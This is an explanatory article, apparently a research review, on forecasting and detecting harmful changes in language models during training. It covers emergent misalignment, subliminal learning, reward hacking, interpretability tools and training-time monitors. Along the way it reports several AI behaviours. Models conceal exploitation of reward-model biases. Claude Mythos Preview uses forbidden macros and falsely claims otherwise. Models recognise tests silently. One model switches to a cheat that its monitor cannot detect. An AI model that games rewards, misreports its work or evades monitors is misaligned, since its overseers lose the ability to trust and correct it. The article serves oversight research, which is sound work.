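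In these cases the internal signal was more sensitive than the behavioural test. But Wang and colleagues measured it after fine-tuning on each mixture, so they were detecting the problem early, not forecasting it from the data alone. They had also chosen the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most. Someone who read the list might have been suspicious, but would have needed a test of the bad behaviour to confirm which features caused it.

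The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the misalignment rate varies with the judge and the scoring threshold. Some apparent misalignment may be lost ability. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical and bad sports advice both gave misaligned answers about 27% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained on bad financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways, so they may not pose the same risks. Wang and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

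A model's present behaviour does not reliably predict how it will respond to harmful training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text. Some were much better behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. This misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang's team took a model trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

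### Predictions from activations measured beforehand

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations measured before fine-tuning to predict how harmful a model's answers would be afterwards. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice or insecure code. Other language models then scored 50 or 100 answers to each question on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

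For each question, the researchers recorded the original model's activations as it read the prompt, and measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear formula that turned those 150 numbers into a predicted score, and tested it on questions they had left out. Their measure of accuracy was

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

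Across three combinations of model, data and questions, the forecasts had an *R*² of about 0.22 to 0.52, where 0 means a useless forecast and 1 a perfect one. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4.

So the activations contained information about the outcome, but a developer could not have used this formula before fine-tuning, because fitting it required the fine-tuned model's scores on most of the questions. The formula predicts which other questions the same model will answer badly, not whether training on a new dataset will do harm. The researchers ruled out chance by shuffling the scores, but that does not show whether the wording of the questions would have predicted the scores equally well.

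The team also took a measurement that is closer to a forecast. Before fine-tuning, they calculated how much of each test question's activations lay along the main directions used by the training prompts. The activations of questions with more overlap later shifted in directions more like those of the training prompts. The average *R*² for this relationship was 0.84 in a middle layer, compared with 0.03 for random directions, but only 0.26 in the last layer. A developer could use the overlap to guess which questions the training will affect, but not whether the effect will be good or bad. That depends on the answers in the training data, which this measure doesn't include.

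Zhang and colleagues also found a much simpler predictor, the loss on the training data, which developers already record during every run. Over a range of learning schedules, this loss had a correlation of 0.75 with harmlessness on 320 test questions, so models that had learned the harmful data better tended to be more harmful elsewhere.

All these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and trains a small correction:

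*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers, *r* is their width, or rank, and α sets the size of the correction. Zhang and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Whether training uses a low-rank correction or full fine-tuning can determine whether a trait appears at all.

### Estimating what one example will do

Influence functions approach the problem from the training data. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Barez and colleagues derive them as follows. Let θ stand for all the weights, *L*(θ) for the average loss on the training data, and θ\* for the weights that minimise it. Now give one example *z*, with loss ℓ(*z*, θ), a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum θ_ε the slope is zero:

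∇*L*(θ_ε) + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ_ε) = 0

Here ∇ means the slope with respect to each weight. Differentiating by ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

*H* · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*)

where *H*, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the slope of *L* changes as the weights change. If *M* is something we care about, such as the probability of a harmful answer, its response to the extra weight is

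d*M*/dε = −∇*M* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*)

For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, its loss on each example is half the squared distance from θ to that example, and the examples are 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. *H* is 1 and the slope of the loss on the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so dθ/dε is 3. Including the 6 twice corresponds to ε = 1/3, so the formula predicts a new weight of 3 + 1 = 4. The correct weight is the average of 1, 2, 6 and 6, which is 3.75. The formula gets the direction right but overshoots because it treats the initial rate of change as constant.

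The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that *H* has an inverse. Both assumptions usually fail for large networks, because developers stop training before a minimum and the loss is almost flat in many directions. Researchers usually handle this by looking for new weights that stay close to the old ones and keep the model's predictions similar, which replaces *H* with a table that always has an inverse. For a model with 7 billion weights, that table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it layer by layer.

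The assumption that matters most to forecasters is that the change is small. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples is a large change, and every update alters the slopes on which the next one depends. A simpler method, TracIn, avoids *H* by following single updates. With learning rate η, one update on example *z* changes *M* by roughly

−η∇*M* · ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

To explain a finished run, researchers add up these terms over its saved checkpoints. A future run has no checkpoints yet, so a forecaster has only the slopes at the current weights. The estimate is therefore most reliable for the first update and gets less reliable after that. Barez and colleagues add that chance factors, such as the order of the data, change the result.

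Influence functions could still help to rank examples before training. *M* can be a behaviour or, as in Kowal and colleagues (2026), a concept the model represents internally, such as a sparse autoencoder feature. A developer could in principle ask which examples in a dataset would most strengthen the toxic persona.

### Subliminal learning

A careful reader might have been suspicious of the insecure code or the bad medical advice. Cloud and colleagues found a trait that can pass from one model to another through data which look entirely innocent. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this form:

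1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

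This seems to happen because the teacher and student share weights. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. The easiest way for the student to learn to generate those numbers is to shift its own activations in the same direction, so it also acquires the love of cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured this shift in 30 students. The average cosine between the student's shift and the direction of its teacher's prompt was 0.63, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The students had moved 26% of the way along that direction.

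Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between the numbers and the trait has nothing to do with meaning and depends on the particular weights, which is why a student that started from different weights does not acquire the trait. The original study included a proof that the student's first update moves it partly towards the teacher, but *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that later updates continue in that direction.

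The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues taught student models to prefer wolves. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with LoRA, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 19.9% of its answers when tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for full fine-tuning of three models, and also reports no effect with plain gradient descent, although the loss fell about as low.

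A forecaster therefore needs to know exactly how the developer will train the model, as well as the model and the data. The same paper offers some hope for internal methods. It calculated, on a reference model, how the cat-loving teacher's numbers would push the activations compared with ordinary numbers, and the difference pointed weakly in the direction of the cat trait. Someone who already suspected a hidden love of cats might have found evidence of it before training, which they could not have done by reading the numbers. Without that suspicion, they would not have known which direction to check.

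### How far good training spreads

Developers face the opposite problem when they train a model to behave well, because they want the effect to spread and often it does not. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Researchers tested the models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those dilemmas were very different from the ones in the test. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

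A forecaster who judged the datasets by their resemblance to the test would have expected the wrong one to work best. Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of overlap that might have done better, because it compares how a model represents two prompts rather than how similar they look to a person. They have not yet tried it on training meant to make a model safer.

Other attempts have been less successful. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI systems that behave badly or well, after pretraining and before further training. The documents about bad behaviour, which came from the *Alignment Pretraining* study, made the model less aligned in situations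 like those they described. This effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

OpenAI's result is a problem for forecasting one stage of training at a time. A measurement taken after training on the documents would have shown a real change, but a later stage with a different aim mostly removed it. In the insecure code result, by contrast, training on a small dataset changed behaviour almost everywhere. No published theory predicts which of these will happen.

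### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the model generates its own training data as it learns, so a developer has no answers to project onto a persona vector beforehand. A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tried to predict reward hacking from one checkpoint to the next in models about the size of GPT-2. It counted a case as reward hacking when the training reward for a prompt rose while the score from a separate AI judge fell. Under the most aggressive settings, this happened in 14.45% of cases. A formula fitted to measurements from the earlier checkpoint predicted these cases with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen case of reward hacking above a randomly chosen other case 82% of the time.

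This sounds better than it would be in practice, because only 38 of the 576 test cases (6.6%) involved reward hacking. The formula caught 30 of them (79%) but also raised 150 false alarms, so only one in six of its alarms was right. Abahana also split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs could appear in both the fitting and the test data. The formula may do worse on a new run.

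Very little of its input came from inside a network:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reward, judges' scores and disagreement between judges | Scores for the model's answers |
| Length, variety and repetition | The text of the answers |
| Drift from the starting model | The probabilities the model gives to its answers |
| Uncertainty about the reward | Inside the reward model, by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much the score varies |

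None of these inputs uses the activations of the model being trained. The result shows that reward hacking is partly predictable, but it is not evidence for interpretability.

### Internal predictors and trial runs

The obvious alternative to these methods is to train a smaller model first and see what happens. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses this approach to forecast when reward hacking will take over on programming problems, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat. The starting rate of cheating was not enough to predict this, since some models that rarely cheated at first reached that point sooner than models that had cheated more.

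Their simulator ignores the network's weights and activations. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, cheat or do something else:

1. It draws a set of attempts at random from these probabilities.
2. It adjusts the probabilities for every problem according to what happened, since cheating that pays off on one problem makes cheating on others more likely.
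3. It repeats both steps until the simulated training run ends.

The researchers learned the rule for the adjustment from real training runs. The simulation shows, for example, why hacking starts sooner when a model makes more attempts at each problem. A model that cheats 2% of the time has a 28% chance of cheating at least once in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64, and one rewarded cheat is enough to start reinforcing the behavior.

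Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-weight model under eight training recipes. The predicted median time was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the larger model under the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because the timing varies too much between runs for five to give a precise estimate. The simulator also helped the team order the problems so that training continued 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

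These results come from one family of small models. The loopholes were known and a program could detect them, and the larger model was trained on problems from the same collection. Still, the results provide a strong behavioural baseline for attempts to forecast reward hacking from activations.

Small trial models are likely to fail when an effect depends on a model's particular weights. A trial model that started from different weights would probably learn nothing from the cat-loving teacher's numbers, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the data were safe. A short trial run on a copy of the real model would avoid that mistake but would take more computing power. Even then, a trial run shows only what its tests can detect. Wang's toxic persona feature helped most here, by revealing a change in fine-tuned models that still scored 0% for misalignment. So far, the best evidence for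 internal measurements supports using them to get more information from a trial run, not to replace it.

Using trial runs to find which examples in a dataset cause a problem also takes a lot of compute. The most direct method is to train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate each example's effect by comparing the models. A developer can use a persona vector to score every example without training a model, and could then test only the suspicious examples in trial runs.

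## Is understanding keeping pace with capability?

Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. To find out whether it is widening, researchers would have to apply the same measures of capability and understanding every year to the newest models. They have a rough measure of capability, but only partial measures of understanding and no way to combine them.

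### How fast capability is growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it, which METR records for a large set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

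The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

A steady doubling time doesn't mean that models improve at a steady rate. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability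 has this problem, because none has a unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of change.

Results on tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison doesn't contradict METR's own measurements, because it used extrapolations from them. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long as METR's, horizons would still more than triple each year.

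### What researchers can compare for understanding

METR can count a model's successes because people know what a correct solution looks like. Nobody has a correct explanation of a large network to check other explanations against, or knows how much there is to explain. Amodei's figures imply that Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent of a model's features, but that percentage depends on a guess about the total. Researchers can therefore follow only one measure at a time.

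Interpretability researchers now study far larger models than they once did. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers extracted features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In 2026, they used interpretability tools to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two of the company's leading models, before release. Measured by the size of the models studied, understanding has kept up with capability, at least inside a company that trains such models.

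The analysis has not deepened in the same way. Some researchers still hope to read a whole network as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) worked towards this with a model that again had only one layer. Features communicate through the running list of activations, which has far fewer numbers than there are features, so the weights appear to connect many unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would still have to work out which connections matter. Turner and colleagues chose a tiny model because they had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific connections of this kind and explain their effects.

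Cammarata's estimate of the share of a network's neurons that people can explain rose from 1.7% in 2023 to roughly 90% in 2026, but the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed in between. He says the 2026 figure depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted, and that in small samples it is closer to 97% for strong activations alone. A fair comparison would require applying the 2026 method to the 2023 model. It would also be worth repeating circuit tracing on a current model to see whether it still gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

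Each explanation takes less human work than before too, though again the explanations differ. Gao's team spent about a day on each simple circuit and tested what it found. Goodfire's AI agents now describe neurons without a person reading each one, but a forecaster can learn much less from a one-line description of a neuron than from a tested circuit.

### Letting AI do the analysis

Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. A researcher who analyzed one circuit a day would need about 4,000 working years to get through a million. People who expect understanding to catch up with capability therefore mostly hope that AI systems will do the analysis.

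The simplest form is automated labelling, in which one language model describes a feature or neuron and another tests the description by using it to predict when that feature or neuron will be active. Anthropic used this method because labelling the 30 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand would have taken one person 250 working years, at one minute per feature.

Research agents do more of the interpretability work. They form a hypothesis about a model, choose an experiment, run it and revise the hypothesis. Better tools, such as Arora and colleagues' end-to-end pipeline for tracing circuits among neurons, make this easier. Agents are most useful when they can check results automatically, as they can in much interpretability work. For example, an agent can predict that suppressing a feature will change a model's answer, then suppress it and see whether the answer changes.

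Other parts of the work require judgement, such as deciding which behaviour to investigate or whether an explanation is worth having. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

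Automation also speeds up the development of new models. The same article mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Research agents will narrow the gap between understanding and capability only if they speed up interpretability more than they speed up model development. Model developers have an advantage here because they can measure success with test scores.

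### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went a step further at Anthropic by training a model to describe activations in ordinary language. Their method works like a sparse autoencoder, with a short text in place of the list of active features. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

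1. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its own version of the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The researchers score the pair by what share of the activations' variation the reconstruction captures. As with *R*², a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

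The score doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each token. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes many more steps than the last.

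The method helped to explain a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in it, and before anything in the text plausibly suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. A forecaster would instead have to predict the behaviour from the faulty data before the model was trained on it.

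### An audit with a known answer

Researchers usually have no known answer against which to check interpretability findings, but they do when a model's flaw was planted deliberately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had given a hidden motive. It had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 kinds of answer that reward models supposedly overrate or underrate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models overrate recipes that contain it.

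Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an AI auditor can discover that a model's odd habits all came from exploiting known errors in reward models. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. When it could not search the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the paper's new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

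If the attempts were independent, ten of them would find the motive at least once in 72–80% of cases. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and a developer auditing a real model would not know which to believe.

An auditor might also choose the wrong layer for the method to read. It had to read a layer just before the middle of the network, because a version trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular biases but not the motive behind them. The method did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found, and agents that could search the text containing the invented study did well without it. The researchers also found that an earlier study's grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. They adjusted the rules until an AI grader agreed with their own marks for 22 reports,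 then applied the final version to every run. The correction was reasonable, but it favours tools of this kind.

Earlier audits of the same model succeeded only with access to the training data, so the tools have improved. But that model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024, and the auditor was much newer. To test whether auditing is keeping pace, researchers would have to plant comparable flaws in each new generation of models and see whether the success rate falls.

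### Descriptions that are plausible but wrong

The descriptions often contain invented details. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Anyone can catch such an error by looking at the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several indirect checks:

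| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies use a private code | Paraphrase the description or translate it into French before reconstruction | Accuracy fell only slightly |
| The description contains inventions | Compare its claims with the text the model read | Broad themes were more often right than details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training |
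| A claim has nothing to do with the activations | Delete the claim and reconstruct again | Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the result was unreliable for single claims |
| A claim is a one-off guess | See whether it recurs in the descriptions of nearby tokens | Recurring claims were more likely to be true |
| The description has no causal link to behaviour | Edit it, reconstruct, and add the resulting change to the model's activations | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme of a poem about half the time |

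These checks make it unlikely that the descriptions are merely plausible stories, but they don't show which statements to trust. A deeper objection also remains, because the verbaliser is a language model with the same design as the one it describes, and nobody understands in detail how it arrives at a description. Its descriptions may include conclusions that go beyond what the activations contain. In the audit, the verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights held traces of the invented study. When its descriptions mentioned the study, that information may have come from those weights instead of the activations. Such a mention is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

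Barez and colleagues list false confidence from incorrect or partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to avoid it by treating the descriptions as hypotheses. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. Circuit tracing confirmed this, finding that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question. AI can suggest explanations quickly, but researchers still need slower methods to confirm the ones that matter.

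Even a true description may be of limited use in forecasting, because it covers what one layer represents at one token, not the algorithm that produced that representation. A model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it.

### Less of the reasoning is on the page

For several years, developers could easily learn how a model reached an answer by reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This method is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

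During training, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a script with macros although its instructions forbade them, and added a line claiming that it had used none. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but nothing the model wrote did, so people who read only its output can miss this.

The same method suggests that models recognise tests more often than they say so. Anthropic found signs of recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. These percentages are useful only for comparisons, because Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any one token showed awareness of a test. A different sample size would have given different percentages.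 In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, this procedure detected awareness less often than the model stated it.

Reading activations also takes far more computation than reading what a model has written. The verbaliser produces about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and they rule out applying the method to every token while a large model goes through reinforcement learning. Training the two copies also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. A trained pair seems to keep working on other versions of the same model, which would save developers from training a new pair for every checkpoint, but the researchers have not studied this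 carefully.

Some recent progress in interpretability therefore only makes up for the loss of readable reasoning. A developer who needs an expensive tool to learn what an older model would have written down knows no more than before.

### Amodei's forecasts after twenty months

In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

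Nobody can directly check progress toward the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Planted flaws are the closest substitute, and the 2026 audit without training data succeeded at most 15% of the time on an old model, far short of the goal. The tools have helped trace real faults in new models before release, a more practical achievement than anything Amodei could report in 2025. But meeting the goal during 2027 would take a much larger improvement than the past year brought.

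It is too early to judge the longer forecast. If METR's trend continued until April 2030, the earliest date in Amodei's range, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 55,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat this extrapolation as a prediction, but the extrapolation does suggest how different the models of 2030 could be from the ones researchers are using to develop the tools.

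Amodei also argued that controls on chip exports to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. At METR's rate, horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so delaying a new generation of models by even a few months would make interpretability researchers' task noticeably easier.

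## What a usable forecast would require

Developers have to decide whether to continue, change or stop a training run long before anyone fully understands the model. A forecast can help them only if it is precise enough to act on and to check afterwards.

### Stating a forecast precisely

"This model may become dangerously good at hacking" is a poor forecast, because almost any outcome would fit it. A usable version might be "There is a 30% chance that, by the time this run has processed 4 trillion tokens, the model will solve at least 40 of these 200 security problems, with ten attempts at each." This specifies a property that anyone with the model can test and a deadline for the change. The property should be something the model does, because a forecast that a certain feature will become active could come true without the model becoming any more dangerous.

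Stating a probability makes it possible to score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the model passes the threshold and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. One result proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, so forecasters need to average their scores over many forecasts.

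Even a very low average can be worthless. If a dangerous change happens in 1% of cases, someone who says "1%" every time will average 0.0099 without having looked at a single model. The useful figure is the improvement over the best forecast from behaviour alone:

skill = 1 − (average score with internal measurements) / (average score with behaviour alone)

A skill of 0 means that looking inside the system did not improve the forecast. The comparison is fair only if both forecasters have the same training plan, test results and deadline.

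Forecasters also have to put the forecast on record before the outcome, which few studies of early warning signs have done. A company that doesn't want to reveal its plans for an unreleased model could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the forecast, and release the text later. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that the text had not changed. The company would have to do this for every forecast, since otherwise it could reveal only the successful ones.

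### How much notice a developer needs

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint once a day, takes two days to analyse it and needs another day to decide what to do. The developer could then take four days to respond to a change in the network, so a warning that comes three days before a dangerous ability appears would be too late, even if it is accurate.

Forecasting also gets easier as the outcome approaches, so an accuracy figure means little without the lead time. In Howe's experiment, the training loss ranked the runs as accurately as the internal alarm did, but with almost no lead time. Forecasters should report their accuracy at several fixed lead times.

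If a warning comes late, the developer may be able to go back to a checkpoint from before the change and lose only the training done since then. Early warning matters more when a model could do harm during training, as an agent with access to outside systems could. It also matters more when the new ability would help the model hide what it can do, because ordinary tests might then never detect the change.

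### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of the training intervals that contain a dangerous change, and in 5% of the harmless ones. This sounds reliable. But if only 1% of intervals are dangerous, then 10,000 intervals include 100 dangerous ones, of which 90 set off the alarm, and 9,900 harmless ones, of which 495 do. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if *r* is the share of intervals that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

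share of alarms that are real = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Such an alarm can still be useful. If it sounds, the estimated probability of danger rises from 1% to 15%, and if it stays silent, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. A 15% chance of danger justifies a day of extra tests, but probably not abandoning a run that has cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A second signal can help a great deal. The table assumes that it has the same error rates as the first.

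| Rule | Dangerous intervals caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both signals must fire, errors independent | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Either signal is enough, errors independent | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both must fire, but they share half their false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

Most of the benefit disappears if the two signals tend to be wrong together. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations would probably share many errors. An internal measurement and a behavioural test should share fewer, and Howe's best rule combined these two. But a rule that needs both signals may miss more real changes, and it may also give less notice because it can't give a warning until the later signal fires.

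All these calculations assume that the developer knows the error rates. The false alarm rate is easy to estimate because harmless intervals are plentiful, but the detection rate is harder because dangerous changes are rare. If an alarm caught nine of ten dangerous changes, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If dangerous changes occurred in one interval in 100, collecting ten cases would take about 1,000 intervals. If they occurred in one in 10,000, it would take about 100,000 intervals, and only about one alarm in 560 would be real. Developers can create more cases by training small models to change in dangerous ways, but these changes may be easier to detect than natural ones.

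Another way to get more data is to measure near misses, because a model that answered 1,000 queries harmlessly still gave some probability to a harmful answer each time. According to Barez and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them estimate the risk of behaviours such as power-seeking actions over up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method needs only the probabilities of the model's outputs, so methods that examine the model's internals have to improve on it too. However, it describes a model with fixed weights, so a developer would have to repeat it at every checkpoint.

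### From an alarm to a response

Barez and colleagues set out a loop for acting on such measurements during training:

1. **Monitor** a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, such as the score on a test of one ability or a progress measure.
2. **Set limits** for that quantity in advance, and decide what to do if the model crosses them.
3. **Intervene** when it does. The developer might change the mix of data, alter the network's design, or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there with a different set-up.
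4. **Re-evaluate** the model to check that the unwanted ability has gone and does not come back with further training.

They report that no published system runs this loop end to end at scale. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, and persona vectors cover all four steps for fine-tuning.

Fixing the limits in advance matters because a developer who has already paid for weeks of training has a strong incentive to explain an alarm away. The limits should also reflect the alarm's error rates. In the example above, about 85% of alarms would be false, so the planned response to a single alarm should be to investigate further rather than stop the run.

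An intervention can also make a monitor unreliable. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on a task where it could earn full reward by cheating. Their monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. When they penalised the model for everything the monitor flagged, it stopped cheating that way but learned another, which it used in about 26% of its attempts. The monitor then reported no cheating, and a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the intervention had worked. The final step of the loop therefore needs tests that were not used in training.

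Those tests should cover more than the behaviour the developer tried to remove. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained. Whether a model memorises a passage depends partly on similar passages elsewhere in the data.

### Checkpoints, repeated runs and disclosure

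A developer needs frequent checkpoints to run the loop. Storing them is affordable. At two bytes per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up about 6 terabytes. A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger, because it must also include the running averages that the training procedure uses to set the size of each update.

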